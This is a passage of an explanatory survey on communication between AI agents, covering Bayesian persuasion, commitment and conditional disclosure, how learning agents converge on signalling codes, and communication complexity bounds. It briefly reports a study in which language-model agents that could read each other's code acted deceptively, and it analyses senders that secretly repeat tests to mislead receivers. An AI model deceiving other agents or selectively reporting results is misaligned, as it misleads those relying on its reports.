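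Deception is also harder to detect than literal falsehood. An auditor can detect a falsehood by comparing the message with the facts, but it can detect deception only if it also knows what the receiver came to believe. For AI agents, an auditor would need a record of the receiver's estimates as well as the messages.

### A reporting rule fixed in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender chooses a reporting rule before it learns the state. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot distort or conceal the result.

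In the component game, the best rule for the sender recommends acceptance for every good component and for some share q of the bad ones. After a recommendation, the receiver's belief that the component is good is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q).

The receiver follows the recommendation if this probability is at least 0.5, which requires q ≤ 2/3. With q = 2/3, it accepts 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 of all components. No rule can get a larger share accepted. The receiver's beliefs must average 0.4, and it accepts only when its belief is at least 0.5, so 0.5 times the share it accepts cannot exceed 0.4.

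Half of the accepted components are bad. The receiver gains 0.4 from the good ones and loses 0.4 on the bad ones, so it ends up with 0, the same as if it had rejected everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, but the sender could also recommend slightly fewer bad components and give the receiver a small gain. In their example, a prosecutor designs the investigation in this way, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty.

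Without commitment, the sender would recommend every bad component too, and the receiver would ignore the recommendations. Commitment therefore increases communication from zero bits per component under cheap talk to about 0.17, but reduces it relative to proof, which conveys the full 0.97 bits. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested these opposite effects in an experiment with human subjects. The subjects responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some deviated from the theory's quantitative predictions.

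Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than committing to a test and to reporting its findings. They argue that this commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a trial before it begins. The result also holds if the sender can withhold its findings but not falsify them, as long as the receiver knows which test it ran.

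Secret repetition of tests is a more serious problem. A test that implements the sender's rule passes a bad component with probability 2/3. If the sender can secretly repeat a failed test once, with an independent result, that probability rises to 8/9. The receiver's belief that a component is good after a pass then falls to 0.43, so it rejects the component. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies senders that can privately run extra tests and choose which results to show. If a sender could benefit from doing this, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, no equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff.

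*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partly reliable commitment, where the announced rule determines the report only with some probability and the sender otherwise picks the message. In the component game, a sender whose rule applies half of the time can still reach 80% acceptance by announcing a stricter rule, which recommends only a third of the bad components. When the rule doesn't apply, the sender recommends all of them, so it again recommends two thirds of the bad components overall. If the rule applies less than a third of the time, the receiver rejects everything, even when the rule is completely honest.

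Verifiable evidence can sometimes replace commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a result by Titova and Zhang for senders whose payoff does not depend on the state. Evidence gives such a sender the payoff it would get with commitment exactly when some optimal rule involves no randomness and the sender would not gain by fully revealing the state. The rule above picks two thirds of the bad components at random. But if there are three equally common defects, the sender can avoid randomness by proving that the third defect is absent from every component that lacks it. The receiver's belief after this proof is 0.5, so it can accept.

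An AI agent could commit itself by running a test program that the receiver has inspected and that sends every result directly to the receiver. The receiver would also need to know that the agent cannot run the program elsewhere first. A promise in ordinary text does not commit the agent, because the agent can break it.

### Disclosure that depends on the other agent's code

A sender may withhold conclusive proof, even if it is free to provide, when it also reveals information the sender wants to protect. The component's certificate might contain a design that the receiver could copy. If copying would lower the sender's payoff by 2 and acceptance would raise it by only 1, the sender will not show the certificate.

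*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives a military example. A country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and war follows if the other country thinks it is unlikely to be strong.

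Their solution is to let each agent make its disclosure depend on what the other agent has committed to do. In the component game, the sender's program would show the certificate only if the receiver's program accepts good components and never copies a design. In the general version:

1. Each agent learns its type and submits a device, which determines what it discloses and what it does. Both can depend on the other agents' devices.
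2. If every device matches the agreed plan, all agents disclose their types to each other and take the agreed actions.
3. If one agent submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves but not with that agent, and take actions that punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents who can both commit and prove their types can support any feasible outcome that gives each type of each agent at least what it could get while the others punish it. Earlier theorems, for agents that could commit but not prove their types, also required that no agent would gain by misreporting its type. Verified disclosure removes that requirement, so efficient outcomes become possible in some cases where the incentive to misreport would have prevented them.

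The theorem makes strong assumptions: the agents share a common prior, can prove their types, can condition on each other's devices, and all trust a common source of random numbers. It also leaves many possible outcomes, and agents may disagree about which to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that can read each other's code but still fail to coordinate on an equilibrium.

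Computer programs can serve as the devices. The simplest program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. It would reject a partner that behaves identically but whose code differs by one character. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead use programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the simulated partner does. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A partner can exploit this, but its gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff for ε = 0.01.

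In practice, an agent also has to show that it runs the code it shares, and sharing the code may reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but send out only what the agents' devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. In 2023 they judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They also doubted that neural networks from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

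Language models can read and write programs, so they can play some of these games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents could read each other's code before they acted. The agents behaved both cooperatively and deceptively, so readable code alone did not make them trustworthy.

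## How do learning agents come to share a code?

An equilibrium is a code that no agent would abandon alone, but this definition doesn't explain how agents arrive at one. The philosopher David Lewis posed this problem in its simplest form in *Convention* (1969). In his game, the sender and receiver have identical interests, and the signals have no meaning until the players use them.

### Lewis's signalling game

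Suppose a device needs a connector of type 1 or type 2, and both are equally likely. The sender sees which type it needs and sends signal A or B. The receiver sees only the signal and fetches a connector. Both players get 1 if the connector fits and 0 if it doesn't. In Lewis's terms, the type needed is the state and fetching a connector is the act.

If neither player randomises, each has four possible strategies. Six of the sixteen combinations are equilibria:

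| Equilibrium | Sender | Receiver | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First perfect code | A in state 1, B in state 2 | Type 1 after A, type 2 after B | 100% |
| Second perfect code | B in state 1, A in state 2 | Type 2 after A, type 1 after B | 100% |
| Four pooling equilibria | Same signal in both states | Same connector after both signals | 50% |

Lewis called the perfect codes signalling systems. They are equally good, so the players need a way to end up with the same one. The pooling equilibria persist because neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, as with babbling in the component game.

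Skyrms (2008) points out in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that a player who departs alone from a perfect code does strictly worse, whereas some departures from pooling don't lower the player's payoff. This suggests that learners should drift out of pooling and into a perfect code. They almost always do when there are two equally likely states, but not when one state is much more common. If 90% of devices need type 2, a receiver that always fetches type 2 is right 90% of the time, and the players may settle on this behaviour before the signals acquire meaning.

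Small payoff penalties for signalling or listening can also keep agents from communicating. In one of Skyrms's examples, state 1 has probability 1/3, one signal carries a penalty of 0.3 for the sender, and listening carries a penalty of 0.1 for the receiver. With the better perfect code, each player would earn 0.9 on average. But if the receiver isn't listening, the sender does better by always sending the signal with no penalty, and if the signal never varies, the receiver does better by not listening. Each then earns 0.67 on average, and either would earn less by changing strategy alone.

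### Why three states are harder than two

With three states, three signals and three acts, players can also end up with a code that works only partly:

| State | Signal | Connector fetched | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B or C | Type 1 | 100% |
| 2 | A | Type 2 or 3, at random | 50% |
| 3 | A | Type 2 or 3, at random | 50% |

This is a partial pooling equilibrium, because states 2 and 3 share a signal while state 1 has two signals to itself. The players succeed two thirds of the time. In state 2, a sender that switched to B would get a type 1 connector, which never fits. After A, the receiver can only guess between types 2 and 3. To reach a perfect code, the sender would have to reserve B for state 2 and the receiver would have to start fetching type 2 after B, and neither change helps without the other.

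A simple model of learning shows how players get into this position. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, give the sender an urn for each state, with balls coloured by signal, and the receiver an urn for each signal, with balls coloured by act. Each urn starts with one ball of every colour. In each round:

1. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal of that colour.
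2. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the act of that colour.
3. Both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same colour.

Signals that succeed early therefore become more likely. Suppose B and C both happen to succeed early in state 1. The receiver's urns for those signals fill with type 1 balls, so B and C almost never succeed in state 2, while A succeeds about half the time. The sender's urn for state 2 then fills with A balls.

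Earlier work had proved that agents using this rule always reach a perfect code when there are two equally likely states. Hu and colleagues prove that with more states, the success rate rises on average and settles, but agents have a positive probability of ending up with an imperfect code like the one in the table. In simulations reported in *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021), about 9% of runs failed to reach a perfect code with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight.

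The failures depend on the learning rule. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer proves that a different rule, which breaks the choice into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, leads agents to a perfect code for any number of states, whatever their probabilities.

### Training agents to communicate

AI researchers train agents on such games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that have earned more reward. Bhatt (2020), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging for Multi-Agent Communication*, uses a common version called Q-learning. The sender keeps an estimate Q(s, m) of the reward from sending message m in state s, and the receiver keeps an estimate Q(m, a) for each act after each message. After a round with reward r, each agent adjusts the estimate it used:

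Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. The agents usually choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try another at random.

Bhatt's agents learned a perfect code when there were three states and every correct act earned the same reward. When the rewards were unequal and one state's second-best act earned almost as much reward as its best, only 63% of the acts were optimal. The second-best act was also safer if the receiver misread the message, so the receiver tended to choose it. The sender then had little reason to distinguish that state from the one in which the safe act was best, and without distinct messages the receiver had no reason to change. Bhatt largely solved the problem by making the sender choose the message from which a receiver could best infer the state.

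In larger tasks, neural networks replace the tables of estimates. The RIAL method treats a message as one more action to learn from rewards. Another method, DIAL, passes the training signal from the receiver back through the message, so the sender learns how a slightly different message would have changed the result. DIAL requires the developer to train both agents together. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) notes that agents trained in these ways often need a lot of experience to form a code, because a single reward gives little information about which message helped.

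### Is it communication or noise?

A high reward does not prove that agents are communicating, because they may be coordinating in some other way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes two tests that researchers use together:

- Positive signalling: the message depends on what the sender has observed. Researchers can measure this as the mutual information between state and message.
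- Positive listening: the message changes what the receiver does. Researchers can test this by replacing the message while keeping everything else the receiver observes the same.

A pair of agents passes only the first test if the sender reports every state accurately but the receiver always fetches type 2, and only the second if the receiver acts on random signals.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compared agents with and without messages in three simulated robot tasks. One robot knew the value of a hidden variable, and the other had to act on it. Messages were limited to two bits per decision, enough to name one of the variable's four possible values. The table gives average success over 25 training runs.

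| Task | No messages | Learned code | Hand-designed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone directs a ground vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms move a shared object | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids succeeded without messages because each could feel through the object where the other was going. The drone's messages clearly mattered, even compared with a hand-written program that steered the vehicle without messages and succeeded 24% of the time. With the two arms, the learned code was statistically no better than sending no messages, although the hand-designed code used the same two bits. RIAL did better, at 0.691, but fell well short of the hand-designed code.

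Chauhan and Bera then repeated the arms task, starting from agents trained with the hand-designed code. The receiver could already use the messages, but the sender had to learn what to send. The success rate rose to 0.857. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training and the agents' existing motor skills. Still, the result shows that agents can learn and keep a two-bit code for this task, so the hard part is finding one when neither agent can yet use the channel. All of these experiments used one family of learning algorithms, and others may do better.

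### Learning when interests differ

The agents so far had the same reward. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender and a receiver on Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does, by an amount called the bias. They used 21 equally likely states from 0 to 1, 21 messages and 41 actions. Both agents were Q-learners that started with random estimates, Q, of each option's value and chose each option with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ fell over time, so the agents experimented less and less. Condorelli and Furlan ran this 1,000 times for each bias from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.01.

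The messages carried almost complete information at the lowest biases and almost none at the highest. Between these extremes, mutual information fell as the bias rose, roughly as it does in the equilibrium that is best for both players, which corresponds to the finest partition into intervals. The agents did not settle on babbling, even though it is an equilibrium at every bias.

At intermediate biases, the messages were often somewhat more informative than in the best equilibrium. In these cases, the agents were not responding perfectly to each other. At a bias of about 0.2, for example, the receiver could have improved its payoff by about 10% by changing only its own strategy. Agents that experimented for longer came closer to equilibrium, so much of the extra information probably reflects incomplete learning. When low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse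 than if it had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan could not explain this result.

### Why learning moves away from babbling

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, explain mathematically why babbling does not last. Their sender is a Q-learner, but their receiver does not have to learn because it always knows the sender's current strategy, including how often the sender experiments, and chooses the best action given that strategy.

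Suppose there are three equally likely states, 0, 0.5 and 1, two messages, M and N, and no bias. The sender babbles by choosing each message half the time in every state, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. Now suppose the sender happens to start sending M 60% of the time in state 0. The receiver's best action becomes 0.47 after M and 0.54 after N.

| State | Sender's loss after M | Sender's loss after N |
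|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The sender therefore learns to send M more often in state 0 and N more often in state 1. This moves the receiver's two actions further apart, which increases the difference in losses, so a small chance bias grows into a code.

Calvano and colleagues prove that an unbiased sender learns a highly informative code if its strategy settles down, its learning rate shrinks suitably, and it ends up experimenting only a little. Each message then covers a group of neighbouring states, the middle state has messages of its own, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the worst code that fits these conditions reveals the three middle states exactly and puts the nine states on each side into groups of 2, 3 and 4. Even this code achieves 98% of the possible gain over babbling.

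The simulated senders never reached full revelation under the standard settings, even when they started from it, because the receiver allows for random messages. If 10% of messages are random, the receiver's best response to a truthful "0.2" is 0.23, which is closer to the average state. A sender in state 0.2 does better by sending "0.15", to which the receiver responds with 0.185. Senders therefore exaggerate towards the ends of the range, and some different states end up sharing a message. When the sender reduced its experimentation very slowly, it nearly always escaped these codes and learned to reveal everything.

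Calvano and colleagues prove that in the 21-state game, the sender's strategy never settles on an equilibrium if the bias is above 0.025. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders in the highest states shared messages, while those in lower states used a detailed code that kept changing. A sender in a low state would start using a higher state's message, and the receiver would then respond to that message with a lower action. Once the lowest states had abandoned a message, it was sent only at random, so the receiver responded to it with an action near the average. Senders in middle states then began to use it, and the cycle continued.

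Both players did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium. This qualifies Garrido-Merchán's claim that the equilibrium partitions are a hard limit for agents with conflicting rewards. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a non-equilibrium code will not survive training. No single code survives in the cycles, but the messages remain more informative than any equilibrium allows.

The advantage depends on the receiver keeping up with every change in the code. Calvano and colleagues show that it is enough for the receiver to learn faster than the sender, but conjecture that a slower receiver would receive less information. An AI agent whose training has ended would probably do even worse, because it would keep reading messages by a code that the sender no longer uses.

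### Agents trained apart

Lewis's game with n states and n signals has n! perfect codes, or 24 for four states, so separate training runs are likely to produce different ones. Chauhan and Bera paired drones and ground vehicles from different runs of their first task. Success was 0.980 between agents trained together, but averaged 0.144 across all 600 pairings of agents from different runs.

The best translation between the codes that Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of the gap. A translation table would have closed the gap if the codes had differed only in which signal stood for which sector. The messages mixed information about where the goal was with information about which way the vehicle had to steer, so the codes may have differed in how they divided up the situations as well as in which signals they used.

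Agents can misunderstand each other even when they always succeed. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents that took turns as sender and receiver in a two-state game. The sender could not see what the receiver did, and neither agent knew in advance which act was right in each state. Every pair learned to coordinate perfectly, but on average the receiver's act differed about half the time from the one the sender would have taken after the same signal.

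Two agents can communicate perfectly while using a different code in each direction. Suppose Ann sends signal A in state 1, Ben sends it in state 2, and each understands the other. A third agent that does not distinguish between senders cannot understand them both. When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent to trained pairs, the average reward fell from its maximum of 1 and was still only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds.

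Groups of three in which everyone talked to everyone from the start almost entirely avoided the problem of agents sending by different codes. The third agent has to read the other two by the same rule, so the group succeeds only if they both send by that rule. Three agents were not enough if two of them never talked to each other. When Condorelli and Furlan matched ten senders with ten receivers at random throughout training, all the senders also learned the same code at a given bias, though this took ten times as many interactions.

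### What pretrained language models change

Pretrained language models don't need to invent a code, because they have learned human languages from text. Two models that have never interacted can both interpret "the connector does not match". As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, developers usually prefer such messages to invented codes, because people can read them.

Further training can also start from a shared language. Calvano and colleagues simulated versions of their game in which senders received a small penalty for departing from a message's natural meaning, or some receivers took messages literally. In these versions, the senders learned to use the natural vocabulary.

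However, agents still need conventions for each new task. Two language models may both understand "type 2" as English but look it up in different suppliers' catalogues. They may also disagree about whether "checked" means that an agent tested the connector or only read its label, and whether silence means that all is well or that nobody has looked. A developer can settle such points in the instructions. If the agents have to work them out from success and failure, they could develop the kind of misunderstanding that Kondylidis and colleagues found, which becomes visible only when a new agent joins.

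## How many bits must honest agents exchange?

Two agents that agree on what every message means and want the same outcome may still have too much to send. In Yao's model, one agent has an input x, the other has an input y, and they honestly follow an agreed protocol to compute a function f(x, y). The protocol is measured by the most bits the agents send on any input, which is the depth of its binary tree.

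One protocol is enough to show that agents can compute a function by exchanging only a few bits, but to prove that they need many, theorists have to rule out every protocol that uses fewer. They do this by looking at which pairs of inputs end up at the same leaf, or endpoint, of the protocol tree.

### Every leaf is a rectangle

In the earlier protocol, the order agent and the delivery agent compare connector types 00, 01, 10 and 11 digit by digit, and stop early if the first digits differ. The protocol's tree has a depth of four and ten leaves. The table shows which leaf, from A to J, each pair of types leads to.

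| Type ordered | 00 delivered | 01 delivered | 10 delivered | 11 delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | C (match) | D | A | A |
| 01 | E | F (match) | A | A |
| 10 | B | B | G (match) | H |
| 11 | B | B | I | J (match) |

Each leaf covers a rectangle, which here means every combination of a set of rows with a set of columns. Leaf A, for example, combines the rows 00 and 01 with the columns 10 and 11. The rows and columns do not have to be next to each other.

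The same is true of any protocol without randomness. Before the first message, all pairs are possible. A bit from the order agent depends only on that agent's input and the messages so far, so it can rule out only whole rows. A bit from the delivery agent can likewise rule out only whole columns, so the remaining pairs still form a rectangle.

Therefore, if the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) lead to the same leaf, so does the mixed pair (x, y′). Each leaf has only one answer, so if the protocol is correct, f has the same value for every pair in the leaf's rectangle.

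### Comparing two strings without randomness

EQUALITY is the problem of deciding whether two strings of n bits are the same. The rectangles give its exact cost:

1. There are 2ⁿ pairs of the form (x, x), and the right answer for each is "equal".
2. Suppose two of these pairs, (x, x) and (x′, x′), led to the same leaf. The mixed pair (x, x′) would lead there too.
3. The protocol would then answer "equal" for two different strings, which is wrong. So each of the 2ⁿ pairs needs its own leaf.
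4. The protocol also needs at least one leaf for "not equal", which makes at least 2ⁿ + 1 leaves.
5. A binary tree of depth c has at most 2ᶜ leaves, so c must be at least n + 1.

In the obvious protocol, one agent sends its whole string and the other replies yes or no, which takes exactly n + 1 bits. No protocol does better in the worst case. With four connector types, n is 2 and the minimum is three bits. *Communication Complexity* (2010) notes that the last bit is unnecessary if only one agent needs the answer. The minimum is then n.

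The pairs (x, x) form a fooling set, meaning that they all have the same answer but no two can share a leaf. Roughgarden uses the same set to show that deciding whether one n-bit number is at least as large as another also takes at least n bits.

### A random check takes a few bits

The cost of EQUALITY falls dramatically if the agents accept a small chance of error and can both read the same random digits. They can then proceed as follows:

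1. Both agents read n random binary digits, r, from the shared source. This requires no communication.
2. The order agent looks at the positions where r has a 1, counts the 1s in its own string at those positions, and sends one bit to report whether the count is odd or even.
3. The delivery agent does the same count for its string. If one count is odd and the other even, it announces that the strings differ.
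4. Otherwise they repeat the check with new random digits, as often as they like.

Suppose the strings are 1011 and 1001. If r is 0110, the agents look at the second and third positions. The first string has one 1 there and the second has none, so the check detects the difference. If r is 1100, both strings have one 1 in the chosen positions, and the check misses it.

Equal strings always pass a check, while unequal strings pass with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose the strings differ at some position and the random digits for all other positions are fixed. Including this position changes the count for exactly one of the strings, so the counts agree for one value of the remaining random digit and disagree for the other.

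With k independent checks, the probability of a miss is 2⁻ᵏ. Roughgarden presents the two-check version, which has an error of 25%. Twenty checks bring the error below one in a million, whether the strings have a thousand digits or a billion.

Programmers know this idea as hashing, in which a short fingerprint stands in for a long file. Roughgarden notes that in some applications the agents can use a hash function published in advance. This weakens the guarantee, which depends on the random digits being independent of the strings. Someone who knows the function beforehand may be able to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

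Ilan Newman proved in 1991 that agents without a shared source of random digits need only on the order of log₂ n extra bits, so one agent doesn't have to generate n random digits and send them all. The agents agree in advance on a suitable list of random strings, with the number of strings proportional to n. One of them then picks a string at random from the list and sends its number, which takes roughly 20 bits when n is a million.

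### Finding an overlap stays expensive

DISJOINTNESS looks similar to EQUALITY. Suppose two agents each have a list of the files they have changed in a project of n files, and they want to know whether any file is on both lists.

Without randomness, a fooling set again gives a minimum of n bits. Pair each possible list S with its complement, the list of all files not in S. There are 2ⁿ such pairs, and the two lists in each pair never overlap. For two different lists S and T, at least one file is on one list and not the other. If it is on S, then S overlaps the complement of T, and if it is on T, then T overlaps the complement of S. Therefore, no two of these pairs can share a leaf.

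Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and then Razborov with a simpler proof, showed in 1992 that DISJOINTNESS needs on the order of n bits even if the agents use random checks with shared randomness and accept an error probability of, say, 1/3. "On the order of n" means at least some fixed fraction of n, so twice as many files require about twice as many bits. The proof is much harder than the one for EQUALITY because a protocol that may err can put input pairs with different answers in the same leaf. Roughgarden recommends this theorem to readers who will remember only one from the field.

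The theorem matters because many practical problems contain DISJOINTNESS. Two agents can encode their lists as an instance of such a problem and use its solution to determine whether the lists overlap. They can't determine that with a short conversation, so they can't solve the larger problem with one either.

*On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (2014) applies this argument to matching, as when applicants and employers rank each other. A matching is stable if no applicant and employer both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The paper encodes two lists in the rankings so that any stable matching reveals whether the lists overlap.

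In *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division* (2017), two players divide 2k items. Each position in the encoded strings stands for one way to give each player k items, so each string's length equals the number of even splits. Twenty items have 184,756 even splits, and forty have about 138 billion. Some versions of fair division inherit the bound for EQUALITY and others the bound for DISJOINTNESS. A version that inherits only the EQUALITY bound may still have a short randomized protocol.

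DISJOINTNESS takes fewer bits when the lists are short. If neither list has more than s files, the agents need only on the order of s bits, however many files the project has. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson found a randomised protocol that does this in about log s rounds. If the agents can send only a single message, they need on the order of s log s bits, according to *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013).

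### Sending the whole table or asking first

A conversation saves a factor of log s in that example and far more in the INDEX problem, where one agent holds a table of K bits and the other knows which bit it needs. Chu and Shen, who also test language models on this problem, describe the table as a maintenance manual that lists whether each of K error codes means a machine needs service. The second agent has seen the error code and must decide whether the machine needs service.

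Suppose the table holder must send a single message without knowing the code. There are 2ᴷ possible tables, but only 2ᴷ⁻¹ possible messages of K − 1 bits, so with messages of that length at least two tables would produce the same message. An agent that wants an entry where these two tables differ would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them. The message therefore needs K bits.

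Allowing errors shortens the message only a little. *On Randomized One-Round Communication Complexity* (Kremer, Nisan and Ron, 1999) proves that it still needs on the order of K bits. If all tables are equally likely, each entry has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that is right about an entry 90% of the time can have at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about it. The message must supply the other 0.53 bits for every entry, because the sender doesn't know which one matters.

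If the second agent sends the code first, it needs log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the table holder replies with one bit.

| Entries in the table | One message, no errors | One message, 10% errors | Code first, then reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 bits | at least 34 bits | 6 + 1 = 7 bits |
| 1,024 | 1,024 bits | at least 544 bits | 10 + 1 = 11 bits |

Doubling the number of entries doubles the length of a single message containing the whole table, but adds only one bit to an exchange of question and answer. The difference is even larger when the entries are long. With 1,024 entries of 1,000 bits each, the complete table has 1,024,000 bits, whereas a question and its answer take 1,010 bits. This assumes that the table holder answers honestly, which it may not do if it has interests of its own.

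It also matters which agent needs the answer. If the table holder dispatches the technician, the other agent can send the code in one 10-bit message, and no reply is needed. Kremer and colleagues use INDEX as an example of an exponential gap between the two directions.

Bounds on the length of a single message also apply to memory. An agent that reads a long log and keeps only a summary is like a table holder that doesn't yet know the question, and the summary is its message. Roughgarden uses this connection to study programs that read data once and have too little memory to store it all. To estimate how often the most common item occurs, for example, any such program needs memory proportional to the length of the data or the number of possible items, whichever is smaller.

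### When neither agent knows what to ask

In INDEX, one obvious question is enough. Roughgarden gives an example in which the agents have to find the right questions as they go. Two agents have the same map of who knows whom among n people. The first agent holds a group of people who all know each other, and the second holds a group in which no two people know each other. The groups can have at most one person in common, and the agents want to know whether there is such a person.

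1. If someone in the first group knows fewer than half of the people, the first agent names that person, and the second agent says whether the person is in its group.
2. If not, the agents can ignore everyone except that person and the people he or she knows, because the rest of the first group must be among them.
3. If the first group has no such person, the second agent looks in its group for someone who knows at least half of the people, and names that person. If he or she is not in the first group, the agents can ignore everyone that person knows.
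4. If neither agent can name anyone, the groups have no one in common. Otherwise the agents start again with the people who remain.

Each round at least halves the number of people and takes on the order of log n bits, so the total is on the order of (log n)². A single message would need on the order of n bits. The problem is a special case of DISJOINTNESS, but it takes fewer bits than DISJOINTNESS usually does because the map restricts which groups the agents can hold.

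For other problems, even two or three turns are too few. In a chain of lookups, for instance, each entry in one agent's table gives the position of the next entry to read in the other's. Paturi and Simon (1986) report that, for some problems, protocols without randomness need exponentially more bits with k turns than with k + 1. A developer who limits agents to a fixed number of turns may therefore force them to send much longer messages.

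### More agents, different channels

With more than two agents, the number of bits they must exchange also depends on who can read each message. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) compares several arrangements for k agents who each hold a list drawn from n items and want to know whether any item is on all k lists.

Agents that communicate through private channels need on the order of nk bits, provided that k is at least on the order of log n. Sending every list in full to a coordinator is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. Braverman and colleagues derive the same bound for dividing n tasks among k agents when not every agent can do every task.

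If all k agents can read a shared blackboard, they need to exchange at most on the order of n log k bits for n items. For each item that is not on every list, they only have to write down one agent that lacks it. With 100 agents and 1,000 items, that is about 7,000 bits instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

But the blackboard model counts each message once, no matter how many agents read it. Language-model agents must process every message they read, so Chu and Shen count every copy delivered. If 99 other agents each read those 7,000 bits, the total is 693,000 bits, more than the private channels carry. The more efficient arrangement depends on whether writing or reading is the bottleneck.

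In a third arrangement, called number-on-forehead, each agent knows every input except its own. Any two agents together know all the inputs, so they can solve this problem with on the order of n bits, however many other agents there are.

Many AI systems have a coordinator that receives one report from each agent and has no evidence of its own. Kremer and colleagues study this arrangement with two senders who cannot communicate with each other. If the senders share random digits, they can still test EQUALITY with a few bits each. If each has only its own random digits, the messages must grow to on the order of √n bits, or about 1,000 bits for strings with a million digits. Developers can avoid these longer messages by giving both senders the same random seed.

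The number of bits needed also depends on how the information is split. Suppose one agent holds the first halves of both strings and the other holds the second halves, instead of each holding one string. Each agent can compare its own halves, and one bit from either lets the other work out whether the strings are equal. *Distributed Algorithms for Large-Scale Graphs* (2013) considers the average number of bits over all ways of splitting an input between two agents. If EQUALITY's digits are split at random and both agents know who holds which, the same agent holds both digits at about half of the positions. The agents still have to compare the other half, so a deterministic protocol needs about n/2 bits. A developer who can choose the split can reduce communication by giving facts that need to be compared to the same agent.

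### Applying the bounds to AI agents

These bounds describe the worst inputs, and typical ones may be much easier. Two agents with independent random strings could compare them one digit at a time and stop at the first difference. They would compare two digits on average, exchanging four bits, even though the worst case takes at least n + 1.

DISJOINTNESS also becomes easier when the lists are independent of each other. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the agents then need to exchange at most on the order of √n bits for a fixed error rate. Lists that include each item with the same probability show roughly why. If the lists are much longer than √n, they almost certainly overlap, and if they are shorter, there is little to send.

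Hunter and colleagues also bound the number of bits agents must exchange when their lists are related. If the lists have I bits of mutual information and the agents may be wrong on a share ε of inputs, they need at most on the order of √(n(I + 1)/ε) bits. Agents that work on the same project probably hold closely related information. A delivered order, for example, usually resembles the order the customer placed. A developer should therefore not count on the agents needing as few bits as they would with independent lists.

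The problems so far also require exact answers, but an agent often needs only a good decision. Some approximations take very few bits. AI systems commonly represent documents as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and measure how similar two documents are by the inner product of their vectors. Kremer and colleagues show that two agents with shared random digits can estimate the inner product of vectors of length at most 1, to within a fixed error, using a number of bits that does not depend on how many numbers the vectors contain.

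Finer approximations can require roughly as many bits as exact answers. Suppose the agents want to know whether two n-bit strings differ in more or fewer than half of their positions, given that the difference from half is at least a small multiple of √n. Roughgarden shows that a protocol with a single message needs on the order of n bits, even with randomness.

The lower bounds hold even for agents with unlimited computing power, so they also hold for agents with less. But a short protocol may be useless in practice if the agents can't reliably do the computation it requires. The parity check for EQUALITY is trivial for a program, but a language model could easily miscount a million digits unless it ran code. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes messages that contain enough information in principle from messages that the receiving model can use. In its experiments,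 a main agent with more context sent short messages to another agent that had to act, and the effect of communication varied with the format of the receiver's input.

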